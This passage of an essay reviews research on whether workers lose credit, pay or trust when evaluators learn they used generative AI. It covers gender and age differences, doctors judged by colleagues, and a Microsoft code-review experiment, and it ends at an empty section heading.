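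The inference argument is about the worker's ability, so it can't justify paying less for the same finished work. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study paid a designer less for using AI, but a client buying one design doesn't need to know whether the designer could draw another without help. In Cetemen and Ozdenoren's model, output from an AI system has value for the firm even though it is no evidence of the worker's skill.

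A client who can't check the work has a better case, since AI may have introduced errors that she will find only later. She could also argue that AI made the design cheaper to produce. Competition may well lower prices for that reason, but it would lower them for every designer, including those who still draw by hand.

A bonus meant to encourage effort is a harder case. By Holmström's reasoning, it should depend less on the report once AI is in use, so a good report should raise it by less and a bad one should lower it by less. This narrows the differences between bonuses, as the example does with ratings, but gives no reason to pay AI users less on average.

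Ability does matter when a manager chooses someone for next year's work, but how much depends on whether that person will have AI. Suppose one analyst has written a good report unaided and another has written one with AI. In the example, if they must do the next job alone, the first has a 66% chance of doing it well and the second has a 57% chance. If both will use AI, the chances are 86% and 83%. The gap shrinks from nine points to less than three because ability matters less with AI.

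Even the three points assume that the analyst who worked unaided would use AI as well as anyone else. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomised experiment, suggests that this skill varies, since participants with more education wrote more detailed prompts and organised their work with the tool better. If the job involves AI, a good AI-assisted report is more direct evidence that someone can do it than a good unaided one. But less educated participants who had used the tool still did worse than more educated ones when working without it, by 0.2 standard deviations. A manager choosing someone to face a client alone has good reason to ask what that person can do unaided.

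A manager may also worry that a junior analyst who has AI do her drafting will not learn to draft. Cetemen and Ozdenoren point out that early-career work builds skill as well as displaying it. That is a reason to have her do some work without AI, but not to value the finished report less. None of this explains why evaluators in *Barriers to AI Adoption* marked workers down for relying on AI even when they were paid only for accuracy.

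### The colleague who gave up her weekend

Many people would object that credit is also a matter of fairness, and that reward should follow effort. Suppose a colleague of the analyst writes an equally good report by hand in four days, and cancels a weekend away to finish it. The client gains the same from both reports, but the colleague gave up more for the firm. If the firm has one bonus to award, she has a claim to it that doesn't depend on a forecast of her ability. She also did what the firm expected of everyone until recently. If her colleagues see that her effort went unrewarded, they may be less willing to give up a weekend for a job that no tool can speed up.

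People who use AI often feel that they deserve less credit for the work. In a survey reported in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026), one respondent would always mention that a piece of work was mostly AI-generated, because keeping quiet would mean "taking way more credit than I deserve".

The usual reply is that nobody cuts an accountant's pay for using a spreadsheet. Freelancers make much the same comparison in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (Hwang, Wong and colleagues, 2026), saying that clients should be no more surprised by AI than by Microsoft Office. A firm that rewards effort for its own sake pays people to be slow. The analyst who finished in an afternoon had more than three days left for another client, and her colleague needn't have given up the weekend. Some of the respect for effort may also rest on a mistake. Hwang and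 colleagues describe the "effort heuristic", people's habit of assuming that work is better if it took longer. A manager who has read both reports can judge their quality without considering the hours.

The comparison with a spreadsheet is weaker when AI supplies the ideas. A spreadsheet adds up figures the accountant has chosen, whereas a model can choose what to recommend. Kim and colleagues found that evaluators care about agency as well as effort, and a spreadsheet rarely reduces anyone's agency. Similarly, respondents to Wei and colleagues' survey felt that work was theirs when they had led it and made the decisions, even if they couldn't have done it without AI, but not when they had only approved what the AI produced. The survey had only 52 complete responses, mostly from heavy AI users in the researchers' own networks, so it is better evidence of how people reason than of how common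 each view is.

Spreadsheets changed what accountants get credit for. Few managers now admire a correct column of figures, even if someone added it up by hand. Fluent drafting may go the same way and earn less credit for everybody. An AI penalty is different because only the analyst who used AI loses credit, while a colleague who drafts by hand keeps full credit for her prose. The argument that less effort deserves less credit is strong when a reward is meant to thank someone for a sacrifice, such as a bonus after a hard quarter. It is much weaker as a reason to cut a fee or refuse a promotion, where the firm is paying for results or choosing someone for future work.

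### What counts as a contribution?

He and colleagues also asked participants to divide authorship for many other kinds of help, and the answers show where people draw the line between a tool and a co-author. Scores run from −3, where the partner gets no authorship, to +3, where the partner gets all of it.

| What the partner did | AI partner | Human colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
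| Checked facts | −1.95 | −1.72 |
| Added new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Turned the writer's notes into a text | −0.04 | +0.17 |
| Wrote the whole text on request | +1.85 | +2.47 |

Participants credited the AI with more authorship for help with content, such as ideas, than for help with form, such as grammar or structure. One gave it none for anything a spellchecker could already do. The analyst gave the model her notes and asked for a draft, and on average participants split the authorship of such a text evenly between writer and AI. But they disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so two fair-minded colleagues could disagree about whether the report was mainly hers. She also corrected and partly rewrote the draft, which participants weren't asked about.

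Participants also attributed more authorship to an AI that wrote a complete text unprompted (+2.48) than to one that did so on request (+1.85). Several said that a person has to begin the work, decide what to publish and answer for it afterwards. On this view, the analyst earns some credit for being responsible for the report, even if the model wrote it.

These scores don't translate into pay or promotion. Ye argues that even a perfect record of who contributed what can't determine whether an AI contribution should reduce someone's professional credit, or who is responsible if it causes harm, because both depend on the profession's norms. An architect and a copywriter might reasonably answer these questions differently.

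### Less praise, but no less blame

*Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp et al., 2023) argues that people who answer for AI-assisted work do not earn credit as easily as blame. A person can deserve blame for harm through carelessness alone, but she deserves credit for a good result only if she puts in effort, shows talent or sacrifices something. AI makes it easier to get a good result without any of these, so credit becomes harder to earn while the standard for blame stays the same.

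Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested this on 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who wrote a blog post by hand, with a standard language model, or with a model trained on Robin's own earlier writing, then skimmed the post and published it. The post turned out to be either helpful or full of harmful disinformation, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

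For a helpful post, Robin received 25 fewer points of credit in the United States when using the standard model than when writing by hand, 19 fewer in the United Kingdom and 12 fewer in China. (A programming error spoiled this comparison in Singapore.) With the model trained on Robin's own writing, the loss was only 4 to 7 points, which could be due to chance. Robin did no more work on the post with that model than with the standard one, so the hours spent on the post can't fully explain how participants gave credit. They may have counted the effort behind the earlier writing, or felt that the text was more Robin's own.

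For a harmful post, British participants blamed Robin 11 points more for using the standard model than for writing by hand. In the United States and China, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. By the reasoning in the worked example, if AI makes good work weaker evidence of ability, it should do the same for bad work, so evaluators who give less credit should also give a little less blame. Participants reduced the credit but not the blame, which left the AI user worse off.

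One explanation is that the participants weren't judging ability when they assigned blame. Robin spread disinformation after barely looking at it, which is evidence of carelessness, and using AI doesn't excuse that. It may even make the carelessness worse, because someone who hasn't written the text has little to do except check it. The participants were also members of the public judging a blogger, whereas a manager reading a weak report might be thinking about competence. The example's advice to be slightly more forgiving still applies to that manager, unless a proper check would have caught the fault.

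Blaming workers fully for careless errors is therefore consistent with giving them less credit for fluent prose, but hard to reconcile with giving them no credit for care. If the analyst's manager would blame her for sending the client a false growth rate from the model, he should also credit her for finding and correcting one, provided he knows she did.

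## Which workers lose the most credit?

Even a manager who knows that the analyst caught the wrong growth rate might give her less credit than he would give a man for the same catch. The main evidence that some workers lose more credit than others for using AI comes from Phyliss Jia Gai, Jiayi Hou and Yanping Tu, business researchers in Beijing and Hong Kong who studied a large Chinese technology company. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* summarises their experiment on how engineers judge AI users. They also tracked who took up a new AI tool during 2024, and asked engineers what they expected their managers to think of it.

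### A free tool that most engineers ignored

One company installed an AI coding assistant, similar to GitHub Copilot, on every engineer's work computer. Engineers could start it with one click, and the company promoted it to everyone after finding that it raised productivity by up to 30%. After a year, only 41% of the 28,698 engineers had tried it, according to *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025).

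In the first month, 9% of the men and 5% of the women tried the assistant. After twelve months, 43% of the men and 31% of the women had. The gap grew from 4 to 12 percentage points but shrank in relative terms, with men 1.8 times as likely as women to have tried the tool at the start and 1.4 times at the end. Among engineers who used it, the median woman sent 222 prompts and copied 15 lines of AI-written code, while the median man sent 327 and copied 34 lines. But individuals varied so much that gender predicted very little about how heavily any one of them used it.

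Most engineers at the company were men, and most of the men didn't use the tool. If women had used it at the men's rate, overall use would have been 43% instead of 41%, so women's reluctance explains little of the low overall use.

### The same code from a man and from a woman

Gai and colleagues preregistered an experiment to test whether using AI damages an engineer's reputation. All 1,026 participants, half of them women, reviewed the same Python code. The researchers randomly varied the supposed author's gender and whether the author had used AI.

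On an 11-point scale, reviewers rated authors' competence at an average of 6.80 without AI and 6.18 with it (d = −0.31). They rated the code almost the same in both cases (7.02 and 6.90), a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewers therefore judged AI users less competent for code of about the same quality, as the inference argument would predict if AI makes good code weaker evidence of skill.

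Using AI cost a woman 0.83 points and a man 0.41. Women also started lower. If the four groups of reviewers were about the same size, the published averages imply these competence scores:

| Supposed author | Without AI | With AI | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 6.98 | 6.57 | 0.41 |
| Woman | 6.63 | 5.80 | 0.83 |

A woman who wrote the code unaided scored about the same as a man who had help from AI. The scores in the table also match LeadDev's *Are you paying the AI competence penalty?* (2025), where men lose 6% and women 13%. The men's loss of 0.41 is unlikely to be chance in an experiment of this size, so Gai went too far in an interview for HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’* by saying that a man's rating stays the same when he uses AI.

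The evidence that women lose more than men is weaker than the evidence that AI users lose something. Judging from the published statistics, random variation would produce a difference this large about one time in eleven even if men and women lost the same amount. Researchers usually want that probability to be less than one in twenty. A repeat of the experiment would need roughly 2,700 reviewers to have a good chance of confirming a difference of this size.

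Reviewers who used AI themselves imposed almost no penalty. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, report that the effect in Gai's experiment was d = −0.46 among non-users and −0.02 among users. Men who didn't use AI were the harshest reviewers, taking 1.79 points off a woman who did (d = −0.89). Gai told HR Reporter that senior men who had not adopted the tool were the most likely to impose the penalty.

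The estimate of 1.79 points probably comes from fewer than a hundred reviewers in each group, so it could be far off. Gai and colleagues also couldn't randomly assign who used AI, and the non-users may have had sound reasons to distrust it. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told LeadDev that the research team seemed to assume adoption was good, without considering engineers' legitimate reservations. Still, on these figures, whether her manager uses AI affects the analyst more than her gender does.

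### Why would using AI cost a woman more?

One explanation is that evaluators already doubt women's competence in technical jobs. Butler and colleagues cite a study of GitHub, a code-sharing site, in which reviewers accepted women's proposed changes more often than men's when the author's gender was hidden, and less often when it was visible. *Decoding Gender Bias* (Craig and Van Effenterre, 2024) analysed 60,000 mock video interviews on a practice platform for software engineers. Interviewers rated women's code quality and problem solving 12% of a standard deviation below men's. Automated measures of how well the code worked explained only half of that gap.

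Doubts like these lower a woman's rating whether or not she uses AI, but they don't obviously make her lose more credit for using it. Suppose the analyst's manager believes that half of male analysts are strong but only 40% of female ones are, and that AI changes everybody's chance of writing a good report as in the earlier worked example. After a good unaided report, he thinks there is a 73% chance that the author is strong if it's a man and 64% if it's a woman. After a good report written with AI, those chances are 55% and 44%, so the man loses 18 points and the woman loses nearly the same, 20. For her to lose twice as much as the man, the manager would have to believe something about how women use AI, for instance that they let it do more of the work.

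Gai's reviewers seem to have believed this. They attributed 40% of the AI-assisted work to the author when the author was a man and 35% when the author was a woman. This difference explains only part of the gap in competence ratings, because women were still rated lower after Gai and colleagues adjusted for it. Each reviewer also judged both the author's competence and the author's share of the work, so some may have given a woman a smaller share because they had already decided she was less competent.

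Gai and colleagues randomly assigned the author's gender and AI use, so they can conclude that each affected the ratings. They can't separate the effect of prior doubts from that of beliefs about who did the work, because reviewers arrived with both. Another experiment could separate them by showing reviewers an exact record of what the AI wrote, identical for men and women. If women still lost more credit, beliefs about who did the work could not explain the difference.

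In the HR Reporter interview, Gai attributes the pattern to being in the minority. She says groups that are heavily outnumbered at work feel threatened, and using AI gives others one more reason to question them. She expects the pattern to reverse where a few men work in a mostly female profession. None of these studies tested this, but a hospital ward or a primary school would be a good place to do so.

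Other experiments, including Reif and colleagues', have found no sign that women lose more. Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, showed 1,030 American adults advertisements for fictional family doctors who either used AI for diagnosis and treatment or never did. Participants thought the AI users were less warm and less competent, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The doctor's gender, age and race did not reliably change the size of this penalty.

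These results could all be right. People choosing a family doctor may have no particular doubts about women, whereas engineers in a mostly male company may have many. Or the difference in Gai's experiment may be partly due to chance. The claim that AI users lose credit has much more support than the claim that women lose more of it.

### Emily and James

Zehra Chatoo, a former Meta strategist who founded the think tank Code For Good Now, ran a simpler test on 1,000 British adults in 2026. She used AI to write a CV and made two versions, one under the name Emily Clarke and the other under James Clarke. Each reviewer saw one version, and Chatoo told them all that AI had helped write it.

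Pringle (2026) reports in *AI generated identical résumés for a man and a woman* that reviewers were 22% more likely to question Emily's trustworthiness than James's, and twice as likely to doubt that she could do her job. One wrote that Emily "can't even write a CV herself", while another said James "just needed a bit of help putting it together". Chatoo concludes that AI use leads people to question men's effort but women's integrity.

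The survey can't support that conclusion, because nobody saw a CV written without AI, and reviewers might have preferred James anyway. Gai and colleagues showed code written both with and without AI. Women were 0.77 points behind men when the code was AI-assisted, but they were already 0.35 points behind when nobody used AI. AI widened the gap in their experiment, but nearly half of it had nothing to do with AI.

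Pringle also reports that James's CV had a 97% approval rating and that 76% of respondents rated Emily's as strong. Approving of a CV is a lower bar than calling it strong, so the 21-point difference may not be a fair comparison. Generation Z men were the harshest group, and were 3.5 times as likely to call Emily's CV weak as James's. Unless Chatoo recruited extra young men, only a few dozen of them would have seen each version. Chatoo's think tank campaigns on the AI adoption gap, and she presents the results as a reason to change how people evaluate AI use. The results may still be right, but Gai's preregistered experiment with an unaided comparison deserves far more weight.

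### Does the penalty explain why women use AI less?

Women may avoid AI because they expect to lose credit for using it. *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (Otis, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) combined 18 studies of more than 140,000 people and found that women used generative AI less almost everywhere. Rembrand Koning of Harvard Business School, one of the researchers, put the difference at about 25%.

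Koning and two colleagues have since extended the work to 76 sources. *A 22% Gender Gap In AI Use That Is Barely Budging* (Ethier, 2026) reports that 47.8% of men and 39.3% of women in these data use generative AI, a gap of 8.5 percentage points, or 22% of the women's rate. The gap has narrowed over time but has stayed at around 16% since early 2025.

In recent American data, men and women differ more in how much they use AI than in whether they use it. *The Gender Gap in AI* (Park, 2026) reports a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, in which men and women were equally likely to say they used chatbots, but men used them more often. The Shorenstein Center's *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (October 2026) includes desktop browsing records that show no statistically significant gap in whether people had ever used AI. Among those who had, men spent 4.6% of their browsing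 time on AI tools, compared with 2.9% for women. But in the Center's own survey, women were more likely to say they had never used AI.

To test whether fear of losing credit was linked to AI use, Gai and colleagues asked 919 engineers how far they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that their manager would think less of their coding ability if the manager learned they used AI. Of the engineers who expected almost no penalty, 61% used the tool, compared with 33% of those who scored above 4. Women expected a slightly larger penalty than men (1.96 against 1.75), and Gai and colleagues calculated that this difference explained part of the gender gap in use.

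Expected penalties seem to explain a small part of the gap in tool use between men and women. Each extra point of expected penalty was associated with about 24% lower odds of using the tool, but women scored only 0.21 points higher than men. That difference accounts for between one and two percentage points of a gap that reached 12 points in the rollout. Average scores were below 2 on a seven-point scale, so most engineers, including women, disagreed that AI use would hurt them.

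The true share could be larger, because one survey question measures a worry crudely and some people won't tell a researcher at work that they fear their manager. But the causation could also run the other way, since people who dislike the tool for other reasons may find it easy to believe that managers dislike it too. The survey supports fear of lost credit as one of several causes of the gender gap, but gives little reason to treat it as the main one.

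Neither occupation nor access can explain the gender gap at this company, because everyone was a software engineer with the same tool on the same machines. Otis and colleagues likewise found that the gap persists when men and women have equal access. Occupation may matter more in the wider economy, where men and women do different jobs with different uses for AI, but the gap also appears within occupations.

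Training is a more plausible explanation. The Shorenstein Center found that employed women were less likely than men to report AI training, mentorship or encouragement to use AI at work, and that men and women who had this support used AI more. Some of them may have asked for training because they were already enthusiastic about AI, though. Seo and Chung add in *When AI Met Gender* that housework and caring leave women less time to learn new tools, and that women tend to rate their own competence lower and see more risk in AI.

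Some women may also use AI less because they object to it. According to *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026), the gender gap in frequent use is wider among people who worry about AI's effects on mental health, privacy, jobs or the environment. Among people who see AI as a risk to mental health and say they understand the technology well, the gap at work is 29.6 percentage points. Reassuring women about their appraisals would not address these objections, and a firm that treats the objections as timidity will misunderstand them.

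If women held back from using AI mainly because a manager might think less of them, the gender gap should be wider at work than at home. In the same data, it is narrower at work in most groups. This isn't a clean test of the fear explanation, because employers often push everyone to use AI, which would narrow the gap at work even if some women feared a penalty. One exception is people who know AI well and worry about data privacy, among whom the gap is 25.0 points at work and 19.8 at home.

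A company could settle much of this with an experiment. It would give every team the same tool, then randomly choose some teams where managers and colleagues can't see who uses it and others where everyone gets extra training. Women's use should catch up with men's in the teams where use is hidden if fear of lost credit keeps them away, and in the teams with extra training if they lack training. If neither happens, ethical objections or plain preference become the likelier explanation. The experiment would have to run for many months, since the gap at Gai's company took a year to reach 12 points.

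### Older workers, contractors and doctors

The evidence about age is thin. Gai and colleagues classed engineers aged 32 or over as "mature-age". After a year, these engineers were about five percentage points less likely than younger colleagues to have tried the assistant, and their median user had sent 240 prompts, compared with 424 for younger users. They also expected a slightly larger penalty. The abstract of *The Hidden Penalty* says that older workers lost more, but according to Çıtak's account the experiment varied only gender and AI use, so it provides no direct evidence for this. Neither Reif and colleagues nor Reis and colleagues found that the worker's age changed the penalty.

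The evaluator's age may matter more, though findings conflict on whether younger or older evaluators are harsher. In Reis and colleagues' study, people under 45 penalised doctors for using AI more than older people did. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance and advise caution. They suggest that younger people may know more about AI's limits, which would make their reaction partly a judgement about quality. The harshest reviewers in Chatoo's study were also young men, but Gai describes the harshest in hers as senior men.

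Rank also affects credit, although Butler and colleagues found that reviewers at Microsoft marked down junior engineers whether or not they had used AI. Contracts may matter too. Kim and colleagues' participants cut AI users' pay less when a contract protected the bonus, so a contractor who negotiates each fee probably has more to lose immediately than an employee on a fixed salary. These studies don't compare permanent and temporary staff in the same firm.

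The largest penalties are in medicine. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, most of them physicians, to read about a doctor choosing a new drug for a patient with diabetes. The doctor either used no AI, used it to check a decision, or relied on it as the main decision-making tool. Participants rated the doctor's clinical skill from 1 to 7.

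| How the doctor used AI | Clinical skill | Overall competence |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.93 | 5.99 |
| To check the decision | 4.99 | 4.94 |
| As the main tool for the decision | 3.79 | 3.71 |

Doctors lost credit for clinical skill with an effect size (d) of about 1.5 when they relied on AI for the decision, and about 0.6 when they only used it to check their decision. The effect among Gai's engineers was 0.31. This doesn't prove that doctors are harsher judges than engineers, because the descriptions of AI use differed so much. An engineer who had help with some code might still have designed it, whereas a doctor who lets AI make the treatment decision has given up the part of the job that her colleagues most respect. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that workers who do the core creative work themselves lose much less credit.

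The penalty for using AI to check a decision is harder to defend. A doctor who decides for herself and then asks AI for a second opinion has shown her own judgement and taken an extra precaution. On average, participants rated generative AI as mildly useful for making accurate assessments (4.30 out of 7), and more useful if the hospital had customised it (4.96). Yet they rated her clinical skill nearly a point lower for checking. Some may have assumed that a confident doctor wouldn't need to check.

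Yang and colleagues invited about 4,000 clinicians to take the survey in August and September 2024, when far fewer doctors used AI than now. Those who replied may have felt more strongly about the subject than those who didn't. Patients also react to much smaller uses of AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults were less willing to make an appointment with a doctor who used AI, even for administration. Their average willingness was 3.32 when AI was used for administration and 3.61 when it wasn't mentioned.

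Doctors have a particular reason to care what their colleagues think of them. Yang and colleagues point out that patients often can't judge a physician's skill, so they rely on other clinicians to refer them to a good one. A specialist whose colleagues rate her lower for checking her decisions with AI could therefore also lose patients.

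## Does the penalty disappear where everyone uses AI?

Doctors have had two more years to get used to AI since the Johns Hopkins survey, and they might no longer think less of a colleague who checks a prescription with it. That depends on why people penalise AI users.

If evaluators penalise AI use because it is new, the penalty should fade. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* suggests this is possible, since admitting to AI use may seem less suspicious once AI is more widespread and reliable.

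If the penalty comes from beliefs about how people ought to work, it may last. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Martin Reimann trace the loss of trust to legitimacy, the sense that somebody has done a job in the proper way. Trust fell less among people who liked technology, but it still fell. EGADE Business School's *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?* reports that frequent AI users didn't react more mildly than others. Kim and colleagues' explanation, that evaluators see less effort and agency in AI-assisted work, also gives no obvious reason for the penalty to fade.

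But ideas about the proper way to do a job change, often because everyone has started doing it differently. Familiarity with AI could also hurt its users. A manager who gets usable AI drafts in a minute may assume the analyst did nothing, while one who has spent hours repairing them knows how much work she may have put into hers.

### Four pieces of code at Microsoft

The most direct test comes from a study at Microsoft in which nearly every participant used AI. Between 13 October and 10 November 2025, Butler and colleagues asked 447 full-time software engineers there to review the same four code changes. In a code review, an engineer reads and comments on a change that a colleague wants to make to a program. Three of the changes contained two to four deliberate bugs each. The fourth, which the researchers had generated with AI, fixed a function that finds the winner in noughts and crosses.

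The changes came from four fictional authors. Reese and Skylar were Level 1 engineers, the lowest of the four ranks in the study, and Leslie and Pat were Principal Engineers, the highest. The researchers randomly labelled one author in each pair as having used AI, and randomly matched authors to code. Participants could learn of the AI use only from the commit message, the short description that an engineer attaches to a change, which ended either "AI was used to assist with code generation" or "No AI was used in generating the code". Each piece of code appeared under every combination of rank and AI use, so any difference in its ratings between combinations had to come from the labels or from chance.

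After each review, participants rated the code and its author. Butler and colleagues combined four of the ratings, including how skilful the author seemed, into a competence score. Authors who had used AI scored about 0.034 standard deviations lower, with a 95% interval from −0.130 to +0.061. This interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, includes zero. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code, on how lazy the author seemed, on whether participants would recommend hiring the author or on how many comments they left. Leaving out the AI-generated change did not affect the conclusion.

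Among the participants, 97.8% used AI to write code, and 55% did so often or always. They were also very comfortable with their managers and colleagues knowing this, rating their comfort 6.17 out of 7 on average.

The authors' rank did affect ratings, with Principal Engineers scoring 0.178 higher on competence than Level 1 engineers for the same code. Participants also rated the code itself as better, more readable and more secure when a Principal Engineer had supposedly written it. Senior and junior reviewers favoured senior authors to about the same degree, and using AI did not detectably change the gap between ranks. But rank had no effect on hiring recommendations or the number of comments, and neighbouring ranks would probably differ by less than the highest and lowest.

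Butler and colleagues used this result to reinterpret an earlier study of more than two million code reviews at Google, in which senior engineers had about 62% lower odds than junior ones of meeting strong resistance from reviewers. The difference could reflect better code from senior engineers, reviewers' deference to a title, or both. By putting the two studies on a common scale, Butler and colleagues estimate that deference could account for about a third of the difference. The estimate is very rough, because a rating in an experiment and resistance in a real review measure different things.

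### How much does a null result rule out?

A study can fail to find a penalty because none exists or because it had too few participants to detect one. A study's statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If Butler and colleagues had recruited 30 engineers and got the same average, their interval would have run from about −0.40 to +0.34, which is consistent with either a severe penalty or a large bonus.

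The penalty of d = −0.31 in Gai's experiment is equivalent to about −0.28 on the Microsoft competence scale. Butler and colleagues calculate that, with 447 engineers, they had a better than 99% chance of detecting a penalty that large. Their interval extends only to −0.130, less than half that size.

Suppose an engineer ranks 50th for competence among 100 colleagues, and the scores follow a bell curve. Gai's penalty would drop her to about 61st. The best estimate from Microsoft would drop her to 51st, and the unfavourable end of its interval to 55th. A drop of four or five places could still decide a close contest for promotion, so the experiment doesn't show that disclosing AI use at Microsoft is harmless.

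The effect of rank also shows that a label could change these participants' ratings, and that the experiment could detect an effect smaller than a fifth of a standard deviation.

### Did the reviewers notice the AI label?

The author's rank was easier to see than the AI label. Rank appeared next to the author's name and photo in a header that stayed on the screen, while AI use was mentioned in one sentence of the commit message, with no icon or highlighting. Someone could respond to the title without reading that sentence.

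Butler and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they had noticed the AI label, but 28 of 238 optional written comments on AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest. Some people clearly noticed the label, and many more may have noticed without mentioning it. The first question after each review also told participants to check the commit message for the author's level, which probably sent some of them back to it just before they rated the author. Only 48% of their answers matched the assigned level, but that doesn't settle how closely they read the message. Butler and colleagues think many took the question to be about what level the code seemed to come from.

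If only some participants read the label, the average penalty across all of them is the penalty among readers multiplied by the share who read it. A penalty of 0.28 among readers would fit inside the Microsoft interval only if fewer than about 46% had read the label. Professional reviewers probably read a message of two or three sentences more often than that, so a penalty as large as Gai's is unlikely, but a penalty of 0.15 could easily have gone undetected.

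Reis and colleagues' study of family doctors had a firmer check. Participants had to view each advertisement for 20 seconds, and at the end the researchers asked what it had said about AI. They excluded the 14% who gave a wrong answer to this question or to one about the doctor's age or gender. The results were virtually identical with these people included.

Participants who did notice the label may have hidden their reaction. Each saw two authors who had used AI and two who hadn't, so a perceptive reviewer could guess the study's purpose and try to look fair. In Gai's experiment each reviewer saw only one author, which makes guessing harder. The Microsoft engineers also had to email their results to the study coordinator, and their employer sells AI coding tools. However, the invitation described a study of how people approach code reviews, and the questions about AI came only at the end.

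Four of the seven researchers work for Microsoft, which benefits if engineers believe that nobody will think less of them for using its products. The team also didn't preregister the study, but they had little room to report selectively because every measure of the AI label produced the same result. Microsoft also published unflattering evidence that its own engineers are biased against junior colleagues.

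Butler and colleagues gave the authors gender-neutral names and pictures to isolate the effects of AI use and rank. The experiment therefore can't show whether a woman at Microsoft would lose more credit than a man for using AI.

Its results could also mean that reviewers assumed everybody had used AI. At a company where 98% of participants use it to write code, a reviewer might not believe the sentence "No AI was used", and would then rate users and non-users alike. In the worked example with 200 analysts, the gap between users and non-users disappears both when nobody uses AI and when everybody does, but in the second case everyone gets less credit for good work. To tell these cases apart, Butler and colleagues would have needed a group whose commit messages didn't mention AI, and ideally ratings of similar code from before 2022.

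### Heavy users who still penalise AI use

Widespread AI use doesn't seem to be enough to end the penalty. Atlassian's participants imposed one, even though nearly everyone in the survey behind the company's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* used AI at work, and about two-thirds used it regularly. These rates are close to Microsoft's, although the surveys asked different questions. Atlassian's experiment also took place in spring 2026, about five months after Microsoft's, so the evidence doesn't show the penalty shrinking steadily over time.

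Gai's participants came from a company where AI was much less common. The published averages imply that only about a third of the reviewers used the company's assistant. According to Çıtak, non-users took 0.90 points off an author for using AI and users took off almost nothing, so a group with about two-thirds non-users would produce the overall loss of 0.62 points.

| Evaluators | Share who use AI | How they learned of AI use | Penalty |
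|---|---|---|---|
| 447 Microsoft engineers reviewing code | 98% | A sentence in the commit message | None detected |
| 1,026 engineers reviewing code for Gai's experiment | About a third | A description of how the author wrote the code | d = 0.31 on competence |
| 961 American knowledge workers reading an email | 94%, from a separate survey | A note on how the colleague wrote it | 24 points less likely to recommend the colleague |
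| Workers scoring others from the same job | All had AI available in that job | A figure for AI use beside one for accuracy | Lower scores for heavier users |

The last row comes from *Barriers to AI Adoption*, in which Almog asked workers to score 20 real people who had done the same job, and paid them according to how well their scores matched the number of correct answers each person later gave. The workers gave lower scores to people who had relied more on AI, even though they had used the same system on the same task themselves, under an evaluator who could see how much they relied on it. This suggests that familiarity with AI doesn't make evaluators more tolerant of its use.

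Besides familiarity, the studies also differ in the task. Both groups of engineers were judging code, which either works or doesn't, while Atlassian's participants were judging an email, where the care taken may be part of what the reader values. Rahman, Alam and colleagues describe another experiment on code, by Singh and colleagues (2026), in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision. Labelling the revision as AI's work rather than a person's had no statistically supported effect on their decisions. But the task can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers in Gai's experiment who didn't use AI imposed a large penalty on code too.

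The label itself may matter more. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all of it, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI, using a highlighted block that included the prompt. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% when the code was complex, but scanned them no more closely. Of the 32, 20 said that the label hadn't changed the criteria they applied. This suggests that a conspicuous label affects reviewers who use the same standards for all code, and that Microsoft's plain sentence may have been a weak test. It isn't evidence of a penalty, because the researchers didn't ask participants to rate an author.

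Labels also differ in how much they attribute to AI. At Microsoft, the named engineer was the author and AI had assisted. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about changes that AI had largely written. All of them had experience of such changes, but 65% said they initially trusted them less than a person's. 29% would pause a review of an AI-written change because nobody clearly answered for the code, compared with 15% for a human-written one. The survey asked about both kinds of change side by side, which invites people to describe a difference, and it measured trust in code rather than opinions of a colleague. Still, the Microsoft result may not extend to changes that AI has largely written, because engineers who don't mind a colleague using AI to write a function may well mind one who submits whatever an AI system produced.

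Familiarity with AI explains some of the penalty. In Gai's experiment the task, the label and the company were the same for everyone, and the penalty was 0.46 standard deviations among reviewers who didn't use AI and 0.02 among those who did. This fits the Microsoft result and Reif and colleagues' finding that managers who used AI were more favourable to candidates who did. But none of these evaluators were assigned to use AI or not, and people who adopt it early may have approved of it before they tried it. Reis and colleagues' participants had fairly positive attitudes to AI and still penalised doctors for using it, perhaps because they were thinking of their own health.

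The evidence best fits the idea that the penalty depends on whether colleagues accept AI as a normal way to do a particular job, not just on whether everyone uses it. Atlassian found almost no laziness penalty among people whose teams celebrated AI and a large one among other people, although both groups used it. Most of its participants may have used AI for chores while still expecting a colleague to write her own proposal summary. On this reading, the analyst's manager could use AI every day to summarise meetings and still think less of her for letting it draft a client report.

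None of these studies followed a group of evaluators while AI spread through their workplace. A firm could do this cheaply by asking a random sample of its managers to rate the same few pieces of work every six months, with the AI label randomly assigned each time. If the penalty shrank more in teams that adopted AI late than in teams that had adopted it long before, familiarity would be a much more convincing explanation.

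### Will people have to explain why they didn't use AI?

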